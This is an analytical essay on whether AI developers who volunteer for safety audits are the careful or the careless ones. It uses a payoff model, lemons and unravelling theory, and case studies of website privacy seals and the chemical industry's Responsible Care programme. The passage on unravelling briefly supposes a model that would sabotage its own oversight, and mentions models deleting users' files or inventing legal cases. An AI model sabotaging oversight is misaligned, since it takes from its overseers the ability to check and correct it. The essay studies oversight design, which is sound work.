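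A state has leverage over a developer if it can do something that the developer would change its behaviour to avoid. The state where the developer has its headquarters and staff has the most leverage. A state also has some if it controls a large market or the computers that run the models. Most of the states that volunteered have little leverage based on where developers are located, because the leading ones are in the United States and China. The European Commission is the main volunteer with leverage from another source, since it can enforce a law in a large market.

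Britain has neither the leading AI developers nor much control over computing capacity. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* estimates that the country hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Britain has built expertise instead. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that other countries became interested in working with the institute after it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That expertise gives developers and governments a reason to cooperate with Britain, but the events of September suggest it is weak leverage when Washington objects.

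A country without frontier developers gives up very little by supporting the statement. Mandatory testing would burden other countries' companies, and an international institution would give it a say it now lacks. The United States would bear more of the burden and already has early access to its own companies' models, so its absence does not show a lack of interest in testing. The request to withhold models from Britain suggests that the US government wanted to test them first, on its own terms.

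BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and ten AI companies signed the Paris Declaration, published on 10 November. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing. They included France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, so the signatory governments had leverage over some of the developers involved. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. It is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

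Countries with little leverage of their own might gain some by acting together. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries could pool their economic influence with California, which is home to several leading developers and is preparing to license private evaluators. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks an international framework will be very hard to create until the United States has a domestic one. If he is right, no number of volunteer countries can replace the United States, which has the most leverage.

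Selection among governments is awkward because the ones most eager to oversee frontier developers are mostly the least able to compel them. The power to compel is greatest in the governments with the most to gain from the developers' success.

### Which checks governments should do themselves

Even a willing government cannot check everything. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes to determine which checks public bodies should do themselves and which they can leave to private auditors. Their cases were mostly American and included aircraft safety, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio devices, company accounts and medical software.

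Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves in industries where the risks were severe and uncertain, safety claims were expensive to verify, and auditors had to see sensitive information. They also did more where a few large companies dominated the market, because a government can manage a small number of audits. Aviation safety and nuclear cybersecurity are examples. Private bodies do most of the auditing for radio devices, because the devices are numerous, do relatively little harm and are easier to test.

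Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a procedure with three steps:

1. Judge how critical the audit is, using the level and uncertainty of the risk, the cost of verification and the sensitivity of the information.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it, or could build them efficiently, given the number of audits needed.
3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits: a public body, an expert appointed by one, an auditor selected by the company, or the company's own staff.

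They would let a company choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. For frontier AI, they conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in testing for critical risks when the tests need access to a model's internal workings or to sensitive information. An obvious example is a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If a public body accredits and supervises them, private evaluators could handle most audits of a company's governance and security, as well as standard benchmarks that need only ordinary access to the model.

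On these criteria, the developers have given private evaluators some of the work that most needs a public body. METR and Apollo are examining unreleased models and training records at OpenAI, where the risks are uncertain and the information is sensitive. Both may do this well, but OpenAI chose them. A government could remove that problem by appointing the same evaluators itself.

The evidence for the procedure is only suggestive. Nine cases can show that governments tend to do more in certain conditions, but not that these arrangements work better than the alternatives. Stein and colleagues did not measure how effective the audits were, and instead assumed that a regime works well when its auditors suit the industry's conditions.

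Their proposal also needs far more staff than some governments have. They estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of people for auditing. The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If each employee cost $200,000, an assumed figure that is low for this field, the US centre's whole budget would pay for 50 people and the UK institute's would pay for about 400.

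Public bodies rate highly for independence in the procedure partly because the public can scrutinise them. That is no longer true of the US centre, which has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press. The news agency also reports that officials were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that the administration could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. An agency can be independent of developers without being independent of politicians who want those developers to win.

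The Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise for the classified tests. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the models, and government agencies would make the final decision. The centres do not depend on developers' fees, because their contracts restrict outside work. But they still depend on the government for money and might hesitate to contradict the agency that sponsors them.

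### What kind of people choose public service

Independence from developers is of limited use if the agency attracts dishonest or incompetent staff. Two economic studies have tested whether dishonest people are drawn to government work, with opposite results.

For *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) had 669 final-year university students in Bangalore, India, privately roll a die 42 times and report the results, with higher numbers earning more money. The researchers could not prove that any one student had lied, but more than a third reported totals that an honest student would reach only about 1% of the time. Those who seemed to cheat were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. The researchers also gave the task to government nurses. Nurses who reported higher totals were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work, which suggests that the task also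 reflects dishonesty outside the dice game.

Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, ran a similar test on more than 800 students in Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world. Their game also paid students for reports that nobody else could verify, so the researchers again inferred cheating from improbably frequent wins. In Denmark, the students who wanted to work in the public sector cheated less.

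Pay and existing corruption probably explain much of the difference. In India, many government jobs offer better pay and security than the private alternatives, and some also offer the chance to collect bribes, which makes them most valuable to people willing to do so. Danish officials have few chances to take bribes, and graduates can usually earn more in the private sector. Barfort and colleagues found that dishonest students cared more about money and preferred better-paid private jobs, and concluded that higher public pay would attract more dishonest candidates in Denmark. Because the two countries differ in many other ways, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of pay or corruption.

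Agencies that test frontier AI look more like the Danish case. They usually pay much less than AI laboratories, and there is little sign that their staff can make money from bribes. Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, gave up equity in Anthropic and moved across the country to direct the US centre in April 2026, which suggests that money was not his main motive.

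The resemblance has limits, partly because a lenient official might be rewarded later with a well-paid job at the company whose model he tested. The government job would then attract people who plan to return to industry, and low pay would not deter them. Neither study tested this, because the researchers asked students which careers they wanted and did not follow specialists between agencies and companies. A dice game also doesn't measure competence. To attract people able to find a dangerous flaw, an agency may have to raise pay, even if this also brings in a few more people who care mainly about money.

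Like private evaluators, government agencies recruit from AI labs. Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. An agency can reduce the risk of bias by keeping such recruits off evaluations of companies they recently worked for or hold shares in.

Politicians can also undo the selection after someone has volunteered. Officials pushed Burns out after four days, and The Washington Post reported that the White House was worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Fall, resigned after three months and that the head of NIST took over temporarily. The centre still had no permanent director in November. Burns had given up his equity, which resolved his financial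 conflict but not the political one, and other researchers at the laboratories may now be less willing to make the same sacrifice.

Agencies can share some of their existing expertise. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to make staff exchanges between their institutes possible, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Exchanges could give a newer agency experienced testers who have not recently left a developer, but they do not increase the total number of people able to do the work.

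## Predicting who will volunteer

Indian and Danish students' interest in government work depended partly on what it would pay people like them. Developers also stand to gain or lose by accepting an audit, so their incentives should help us predict which kind of developer will volunteer.

### What a developer gains and loses

Suppose that an audit ends in a pass or a failure and that the evaluator publishes the result. A developer that wants to come out ahead on average should volunteer if

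pB − (1 − p)L − k > 0

Here p is the developer's chance of passing, B is what it gains from a pass in sales, investment or goodwill, and L is what it loses from a published failure. The burden of opening up, k, covers staff time and the risk of leaked secrets, and the developer bears it whatever the result.

Take two invented developers, one careful and one careless. For both, opening up costs 12 and a published failure costs 30.

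| Audit | Developer | p | B | pB − (1 − p)L − k | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | Careful | 0.98 | 10 | 9.8 − 0.6 − 12 = −2.8 | Stays out |
| Lax | Careless | 0.95 | 20 | 19 − 1.5 − 12 = 5.5 | Joins |
| Rigorous but unrecognised | Careful | 0.95 | 10 | 9.5 − 1.5 − 12 = −4 | Stays out |
| Rigorous but unrecognised | Careless | 0.30 | 20 | 6 − 21 − 12 = −27 | Stays out |
| Rigorous and trusted | Careful | 0.95 | 20 | 19 − 1.5 − 12 = 5.5 | Joins |
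| Rigorous and trusted | Careless | 0.30 | 30 | 9 − 21 − 12 = −24 | Stays out |

Almost anyone can pass the lax audit, so a developer's decision to volunteer depends on how much it would gain from passing. The careful developer already has a good reputation and would gain only 10, which is less than it would lose by opening up to the audit. The careless developer is more widely doubted and would gain 20. Only the careless developer volunteers, so selection is adverse.

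Now suppose the organisers make the audit rigorous. The careless developer's chance of passing falls to 30%, so it drops out. The careful developer does not join either, because it is now slightly more likely to fail and a pass is still worth only 10 to it while buyers cannot tell the new audit from the old one. Making an audit more rigorous can therefore leave a scheme with no participants if buyers do not recognise the change. Once buyers trust the audit, a pass is worth more to both developers, but only the careful one is likely enough to pass for joining to be worthwhile, so selection is advantageous.

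Until a new, rigorous scheme has a reputation, its organisers will therefore struggle to attract the volunteers they need to build one. They could shorten this period by paying some of the developers' costs. If k fell from 12 to 7, the careful developer would gain 1 from the unrecognised audit, while the careless one would still lose 22.

Rearranging the formula gives the lowest chance of passing at which a developer should volunteer:

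p > (L + k) / (B + L)

This threshold is 0.84 when a pass is worth 20 and 0.70 when it is worth 30. When a pass is worth 10, the threshold is above 1, so even a developer certain to pass would stay out. The same is true whenever a pass is worth less than the cost of opening up to an audit.

The threshold also depends on whether failures become public, so a rigorous audit can still attract careless developers if they control which results are published. If the careless developer could suppress a failure, L would be zero and its average loss from the trusted audit would shrink from 24 to 3. If it could also retake the audit once at no extra cost, and the two results were independent, its chance of at least one pass would rise to 51%. It would then join and gain 3.3 on average.

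The prediction for the lax audit depends on a pass being worth more to the careless developer. If it were worth 20 to both, both would join. Evidence from other markets gives the assumption some support. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the research, Dranove and Jin (2010) say that good reviews may be especially helpful to companies without a strong brand. For example, strong reviews in the magazine Consumer Reports are widely thought to have helped Japanese carmakers break into the American market in the 1970s. One study in the survey found that parents choosing childcare took less notice of accreditation when a centre was long established. Dranove and Jin also suggest that reputable sellers may not need certification, which could help explain why websites with a privacy seal proved less trustworthy than those without one.

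But an unknown company may be careful, and the Japanese cars were good. A careful newcomer would gain much more from a pass than a careless developer with a famous name. So a lax audit attracts the developers that outsiders doubt, and selection is adverse only if those doubts are mostly justified.

### When clients cannot see an evaluator's rigour

An evaluator also loses out when its audit goes unrecognised, because it has done expensive work that nobody will pay extra for. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to explain what happens in such a market. Owners know whether their car is good or a "lemon", but buyers do not, so all cars sell at the same price. That price reflects the average car and is too low for many owners of good cars, who leave the market just as low-cost customers leave an insurer that charges everyone the same.

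*Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004) gives a numerical example of this. A good car is worth $2,000 to a buyer, and its owner will accept $1,600. A lemon is worth $1,000 to a buyer, and its owner will accept $800. If 40% of the cars are lemons, buyers will pay $1,600 for a car of unknown quality, and every car can sell. If half are lemons, buyers will pay only $1,500, so the owners of good cars keep them and only lemons sell. A fairly small rise in the share of lemons removes all the good cars from sale, even though buyers would still pay $2,000 for a car they knew was good.

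When cars span a full range of quality, the market can disappear. Akerlof supposes that cars vary evenly from worthless to excellent and that buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. At any price, owners offer only the cars they value at or below that price. The average car on offer is therefore worth half the price to its owner and three quarters of the price to a buyer, so nobody buys.

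The same could happen with audits, with thorough audits as the good cars and superficial ones as the lemons. If half the evaluators are superficial and clients cannot tell which, clients will offer $1,500 for work that costs a thorough evaluator $1,600. The thorough evaluator must then cut corners or close. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, raises a similar worry in *The Launch of AVERI*. He wants demand for audits to grow but fears that auditors will start "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines and make money. He does not claim this has already happened.

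The problem is worse for audits than for cars, because a car buyer wants a good car but a developer hiring an evaluator may want an easy pass. Dranove and Jin give the example of American garages that test cars' exhaust emissions, where an inspector may pass a failing car because a reputation for easy passes brings in business. Drivers can tell which inspectors are lax and prefer them, while the people who breathe the air would prefer strict ones but don't get to choose. Likewise, even a careful developer in the example above would choose the lax audit over the rigorous one if it had to have one of them, because it would lose 2.8 rather than 4. Pressing developers to get audited without teaching buyers to tell audits apart would therefore send business to the lax evaluators.

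Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing as remedies. A guarantee works best when defects show up soon and the guarantor can afford to pay for them, but a dangerous flaw in an AI model might stay hidden for years or cause more damage than any evaluator could cover. A brand lets clients punish poor work by going elsewhere, provided they find out about it. Dranove and Jin describe a model of credit rating agencies in which reputation keeps the agencies honest only if much of their income comes from rating simple assets, whereas frontier AI models are complex. Licensing avoids these two problems but leaves whoever issues the licence to judge quality. Akerlof points out that certifiers must be credible too. A talented student, for example, gains little from a diploma if employers distrust the school.

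The lemons argument applies mainly to evaluators that depend on fees. METR relies on donors instead, so low prices cannot drive it out. But if donors could not tell thorough evaluators from superficial ones, they might well fund both alike, just as Akerlof's car buyers pay the same price for good and bad cars.

### When outsiders treat silence as bad news

A second argument from economics leads to almost the opposite prediction. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that sellers who can prove their quality at no cost will do so, because buyers will assume the worst of any seller who stays silent.

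Autor illustrates this with paintings whose values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. Each painting is worth 50% more to buyers. Appraisals are free and always accurate. Suppose that only owners of paintings worth at least $75,000 to them get one. Buyers then know that the unappraised paintings are worth less than $75,000 to their owners, and $37,500 on average, so they will pay $56,250 for one. Every owner whose painting is worth more than that now wants an appraisal too. Once those owners get one, buyers will pay only about $42,200 for an unappraised painting, which gives more owners a reason to get an appraisal. This repeats until only the owner of a worthless painting has no reason to get one.

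Economists call this process unravelling. Autor describes it as roughly the inverse of the lemons problem, in which bad products lower the price of good ones because nobody can check quality. In unravelling, quality can be checked, so good products lower the price of bad ones. If it worked among frontier developers, the safest would accept an audit, the next safest would follow to avoid suspicion, and soon only the most dangerous would refuse. Voluntary oversight would then be enough. In the volunteering formula, staying out would no longer be worth zero, and the careless developer would accept even the trusted, rigorous audit if refusing it meant a loss of more than 24.

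Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result. Frontier AI meets few of them.

| Assumption | Does it hold for frontier developers? |
|---|---|
| Quality is a single, well-defined thing | No: safety includes resistance to misuse, theft and unintended behaviour |
| Sellers know their own quality, and buyers do not | Partly: developers do not fully understand their models |
| Disclosure is free | No: it takes up staff time and exposes secrets |
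| Sellers do not respond strategically to one another | No: there are only a few close rivals |
| Buyers will pay for any improvement | Doubtful: much of the harm would fall on other people |
| Buyers all want the same thing | No: a defence ministry and a student have different concerns |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Doubtful, especially while audits are new |
| Buyers know the range of quality on offer | No: there is no agreed measure of safety |

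Cost has the simplest effect. Autor calculates that if an appraisal costs $5,000, owners of paintings worth less than $10,000 will not get one, because a buyer would not pay enough to cover both the fee and the painting. The lack of an appraisal still suggests low quality in this example, but every painting costs the same to appraise. A small, careful AI developer might find an audit much harder to afford than a large, careless one would, and buyers would then group it with careless developers. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that costly certification can hurt in this way, by lowering the average quality of uncertified goods and pushing some high-quality producers out of the market.

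*Certification Design with Common Values* describes a 1985 result by the economist Ronald Dye that shows why the sellers' knowledge matters. If some sellers don't know their own quality, those with bad news can keep quiet and pass for sellers with no news. Similarly, outsiders can't distinguish a developer that has never tested whether its model would sabotage its own oversight from one that ran the test and withheld a bad result. A duty to publish can even discourage testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish whatever it found.

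When quality has several parts, a seller can also choose which part to prove. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman who displays a chart showing that one model has lower lifetime costs. A wary customer would wonder how often that model breaks down. A developer could similarly invite evaluators to test whether its model helps with biological weapons, where its safeguards are strong, and never mention its weak protection against theft of the model.

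Unravelling also needs buyers who are sceptical of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game in which some players had private information and others had to act without it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the informed players accurately predicted how the others would act, and those who withheld more did so in line with their predictions. Outsiders judging AI developers get very little feedback, since there are few developers and their worst failures should be rare.

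A firm may stay silent about its high quality, even if disclosure is free, to avoid a price war. Hotz and Xiao (2009) show that when products differ in several ways and customers have different tastes, more information can make customers more willing to switch, which starts such a war. Dranove and Jin report that Jin found signs of strategic behaviour among American health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer. About half of them voluntarily disclosed their quality. Some of the rest had already reported their results to the body that collected them and then told it not to publish, so cost was not the main obstacle to disclosure.

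An entire industry may stay silent about a danger that is worse than people think. No cigarette maker wanted to discuss long-term harm, even if its own brand was less harmful, because doing so would have reduced demand for every brand. If the public underestimates the danger from frontier AI, a relatively safe developer might keep quiet for the same reason.

Unravelling has failed in much simpler markets than AI. Before American law required nutrition labels, many makers of fattier salad dressings did not state the fat content, although they could have done so cheaply and credibly. Fat content varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, and the fattiest lost significant sales once the law required labels, so shoppers had evidently not been assuming the worst about dressings without them.

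An AI developer's refusal to be audited is usually weak evidence of danger. The evidence is stronger if the audit is cheap and narrow, the developer clearly received the offer, and comparable rivals accepted it on the same terms.

### Whether careful developers lose out without audits

Brundage and colleagues claim that frontier AI markets without credible audits are prone to adverse selection, in which careless developers make the same promises as careful ones at lower cost. They present no data for this, but the claim is essentially Akerlof's argument about used cars, so we can check how well the AI market meets that argument's conditions.

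Buyers must be unable to judge quality for themselves, and they can judge some risks better than others. Customers will notice if a model deletes their files or invents legal cases, and its developer will lose business. But years of using a model for office work would not reveal whether it could help a terrorist make a biological weapon.

The claim also requires that buyers would pay for quality if they could verify it, and it is weaker on this point. Most victims of a biological attack would not be customers of the developer whose model assisted it. If customers would not pay extra to protect strangers, a careless developer would keep its cost advantage even after a perfect audit exposed it. Information alone would not solve the underlying problem, which would be that developers do not pay for the harm they cause. The claim is more convincing for unreliable products and stolen customer data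 than for catastrophic misuse.

An audit can matter more when it is relied on by whoever would pay for the harm. In 1894 American fire insurers set up the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee. Dranove and Jin say this let makers of good devices distinguish themselves from inferior competitors. Brundage and colleagues hope insurers will do something similar for AI by offering better terms to businesses that choose audited models, and they cite a standard proposed by the AI Underwriting Company. That company has a commercial interest in the idea, employs two of the paper's authors and helps fund AVERI.

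Autor suggests a rough check on any claim of a lemons problem, which is whether somebody is already trying to solve it. Developers quote outside evaluators in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's behaviour and risks, and some have let in embedded evaluators. This is consistent with a lemons problem, but developers could also be responding to political pressure. A better test would be whether careful developers gained customers, or spent more on safety, once buyers could verify their claims. Brundage and colleagues do not make this comparison.

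If the market for AI does suffer from adverse selection, careful developers are losing sales to competitors who make false claims, so they have the most to gain from a trusted, rigorous audit. They would therefore be more likely than careless developers to volunteer for one, which is advantageous selection into the audit. If only a lax audit is available, careless developers can buy a pass to support their false claims, and careful developers are no better off.

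Careful developers have another reason to want their rivals audited. Brundage and colleagues note that after the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, distrust spread from company to company and lasted for years. A disaster at one AI developer might similarly hurt them all. But a careful developer cannot prevent a rival's disaster by being audited itself, so this gives it more reason to support compulsory audits than to volunteer.

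### The sincere but overconfident volunteer

A developer has to estimate its own chance of passing, and its estimate may be badly wrong. Suppose the careless developer thinks it has a 90% chance of passing the trusted, rigorous audit, when the true figure is 30%. It expects to gain 27 − 3 − 12 = 12 and volunteers, although on average it will lose 24. It is even keener to volunteer than the careful developer, which expects to gain 5.5.

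The careful developer may make the opposite mistake. If it has spent years finding strange faults in its own models, it might estimate its chance of passing at 80% when the true figure is 95%. It would then expect to lose 2 and stay out. If both developers misjudge their chances in these ways, even a rigorous and trusted audit would produce adverse selection.

Some developers may overrate themselves. Brundage and colleagues say that developers have a limited ability to understand and anticipate the risks of their own systems. They also cite research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings. This evidence does not show that overconfidence is more common among careless developers than careful ones.

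An overconfident developer is less competent than it believes, but it may be honest, and a good scheme should encourage it to join. A rigorous evaluator can show it what it has missed, though a lax one would probably pass it and leave it more confident than before. The terms a volunteer asks for may help distinguish an overconfident developer from a dishonest one. A developer that sincerely expects to pass has little reason to keep evaluators away from particular models or records, whereas a dishonest developer needs to. This clue is imperfect because honest developers also have secrets to protect.

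Punishing every failure heavily would discourage these sincere volunteers once they saw what happened to the first to fail. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their computer systems, often help the company fix faults as they find them instead of issuing a single verdict. If an AI audit worked like this and the loss from a failure fell from 30 to 10, the minimum chance of passing at which a developer should volunteer for the trusted audit would fall from 70% to 55%. More developers with faults to fix would then volunteer. Some would be hoping for a lucky pass, so the evaluator would have to check the repairs before passing them.

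## Comparing volunteers with non-volunteers in other industries

The volunteering formula predicts that a lax scheme will attract companies that outsiders doubt, while a rigorous and trusted one will attract careful companies. Testing this requires a measure of trustworthiness that covers both volunteers and non-volunteers. The measure must come from outside the scheme, because a certifier's records cover only its members. Website privacy seals and the American chemical industry come close to meeting these conditions.

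### Website trust seals

Private certifiers sell websites a seal to display as a sign that the site is safe or respects visitors' privacy. The best-known certifier was TRUSTe, whose customers included Microsoft and eBay. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one, using about half a million of the most visited websites.

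His measure came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited and tested sites automatically. The software gave a different email address to every form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also installed each site's programs on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Visitors and certifiers mostly lacked this information.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
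|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. About 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had obtained the seal, compared with 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less if it had the seal. Despite this adverse selection, almost 95% of the certified sites passed SiteAdvisor's tests.

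Edelman controlled for traffic, because popular sites might be both safer and more likely to get a seal, and for whether an address ended in .com or .org, because commercial sites might differ from the rest. A harder objection is that a site with forms and downloads has more ways to fail than a page of text. When he compared only sites with such features, the gap narrowed but remained statistically significant.

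TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that on average 12% of applicants do not earn a seal and that every successful applicant has to change its policies, practices or website first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy.

The 12% failure rate shows that TRUSTe did some screening, but not that the applicants who passed were better than sites that never applied. The compulsory changes could strengthen Edelman's case, because if they improved the applicants' sites, those sites were even worse beforehand. SiteAdvisor's strictness does not explain the gap unless SiteAdvisor was stricter with certified sites than with others.

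TRUSTe's objection about privacy is stronger. Its rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer, so a site could obey every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good business practice, so SiteAdvisor's tests fairly measure what they cared about. But a failed test is weak evidence that a site broke its privacy promises. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

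TRUSTe said a database error had put FunWebProducts, a site Edelman criticised by name, on its member list. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the list had also included several nearly identical sites from the same company, and named six of them. If all seven sites were among the 50 untrustworthy ones and none really had a seal, 43 of the remaining 917 certified sites, or 4.7%, would still have been untrustworthy.

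A bigger weakness is that Edelman observed sites after they had obtained the seal. Some may have behaved well until they got it and then lowered their standards, which would be moral hazard. He says two of the companies he criticised, Direct Revenue and MaxMoolah, had bad practices all along, but two examples don't show that the other certified sites did.

TRUSTe's members seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 certified sites in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measure, compared with 2.3% of 1,550 in January 2001 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman suggests that respectable founding members gave the seal a good name, which dubious sites could then exploit before visitors noticed the change. However, he judged the early members by how they behaved years later, and some dishonest sites from 1998 may have closed before SiteAdvisor could test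 them. If his explanation is right, the quality of a scheme's first volunteers is a poor guide to the quality of later ones.

BBBOnline, run by the Better Business Bureau, was stricter than TRUSTe, which relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. Applicants for BBBOnline's privacy seal had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and comply with about three dozen rules. Three of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for other sites. That difference is not statistically significant, so the result is better evidence that BBBOnline avoided serious adverse selection than that it attracted unusually good sites.

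BBBOnline reported issuing only 631 certificates for its strict privacy seal. It had a backlog of applications and later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. It's unclear how far the low number was due to the rules deterring sites and how far to the bureau's slow reviews. The bureau also ran a reliability seal, which had about 50,000 members, and scrutinised each of them less. Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy than the holders of the privacy seal. A difference in brand cannot easily explain this, because both seals carried the bureau's name, but they may have appealed to different kinds of business.

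### Polluters in Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets and reported their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No outsider had to check the reports, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

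King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They could compare members with non-members because federal law required plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. King and Lenox turned these reports into a score for each company:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
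2. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.
3. They averaged the results across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight.

In 1990, companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were companies in dirtier branches of the industry. Members also tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals. These figures come from the programme's first full year, so it had little time to cause the difference in pollution. That makes them better evidence of selection than Edelman's figures, which came from sites that might have had a seal for years.

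But the trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership, and companies could not join the programme any other way. Many of the 1990 members had probably joined the association earlier for its lobbying, so their membership may reveal little about their attitude to the programme. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 knew what they would have to adopt, so their decision to join is better evidence. They too were dirtier than companies that stayed out, although this tendency was weaker.

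King and Lenox raise two further doubts. Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully. They may also have produced more per worker, in which case a prediction of their emissions based on the number of employees would have been too low.

Responsible Care does not seem to have made up for attracting poor performers, since King and Lenox found no evidence in either of their analyses that joining improved companies. In the main analysis, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so we should not conclude that joining made companies worse.

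The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and others may have shifted their attention to companies outside the programme. If so, membership protected the dirtier companies from some of the pressure that was making others improve.

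The dirtier companies may have had reasons for joining other than deception. King and Lenox think membership worked partly as insurance, because a company accused of negligence could show that it had followed accepted practice. However, *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, a later study of ten years of chemical industry data, found evidence that companies took part to maintain a programme that benefited the industry generally, rather than to gain a benefit reserved for participants. Barnett and King also found signs of a shared benefit, as the programme reduced the harm that spread from participants to the wider industry. Heavy polluters could have had a sincere interest in maintaining such a programme, since stricter regulation would cost them more.

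Selection can also affect which industries create such programmes. Nash observes that environmental codes have emerged in industries that citizens and governments see as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. Comparing industries with and without codes could therefore make the codes look harmful even if they helped.

### The threat of expulsion

Lenox and Jennifer Nash later compared four trade association programmes, including Responsible Care, to look for adverse selection. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) draws on his research with both Nash and King to argue that programmes without explicit penalties are likely to attract companies that want the reputation without the effort.

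Expulsion matters because a trade association has few other penalties. Fines could lead to trouble with competition authorities, and members cannot legally organise a boycott of an offender. A member can also escape lesser penalties by leaving. In the volunteering formula, a credible threat of expulsion makes joining less attractive to careless companies, because they are more likely to lose the benefits of membership and suffer public embarrassment. The threat has little effect on a company that expects to comply.

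Threatening to remove members has much less effect if nobody carries out the threat. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored Responsible Care, but it never did. TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in its first ten years, according to a company fact sheet that Edelman cites. Its published reports covered 3,416 complaints received since January 2003, none of which had led it to require a member to change anything. TRUSTe disputes this and says that complaints led it to terminate Gratis Internet's membership before New York's attorney general sued the company. Like credit rating agencies, TRUSTe took fees from the companies it assessed.

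The American nuclear industry had a stronger threat. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations assessed plants itself but could pass its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. King and Lenox report that it did this twice, and that the regulator ordered a shutdown in one case. They cite the researcher Joseph Rees, who credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so we cannot attribute all of this success to the regulator's backing.

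Responsible Care later became stricter. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), by 2002 the industry had replaced the original codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Citing a federal government report, Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* says King and Lenox's research contributed directly to these improvements. King and Lenox's findings about who joined apply to the weaker programme of the 1990s.

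### Companies that report their own violations

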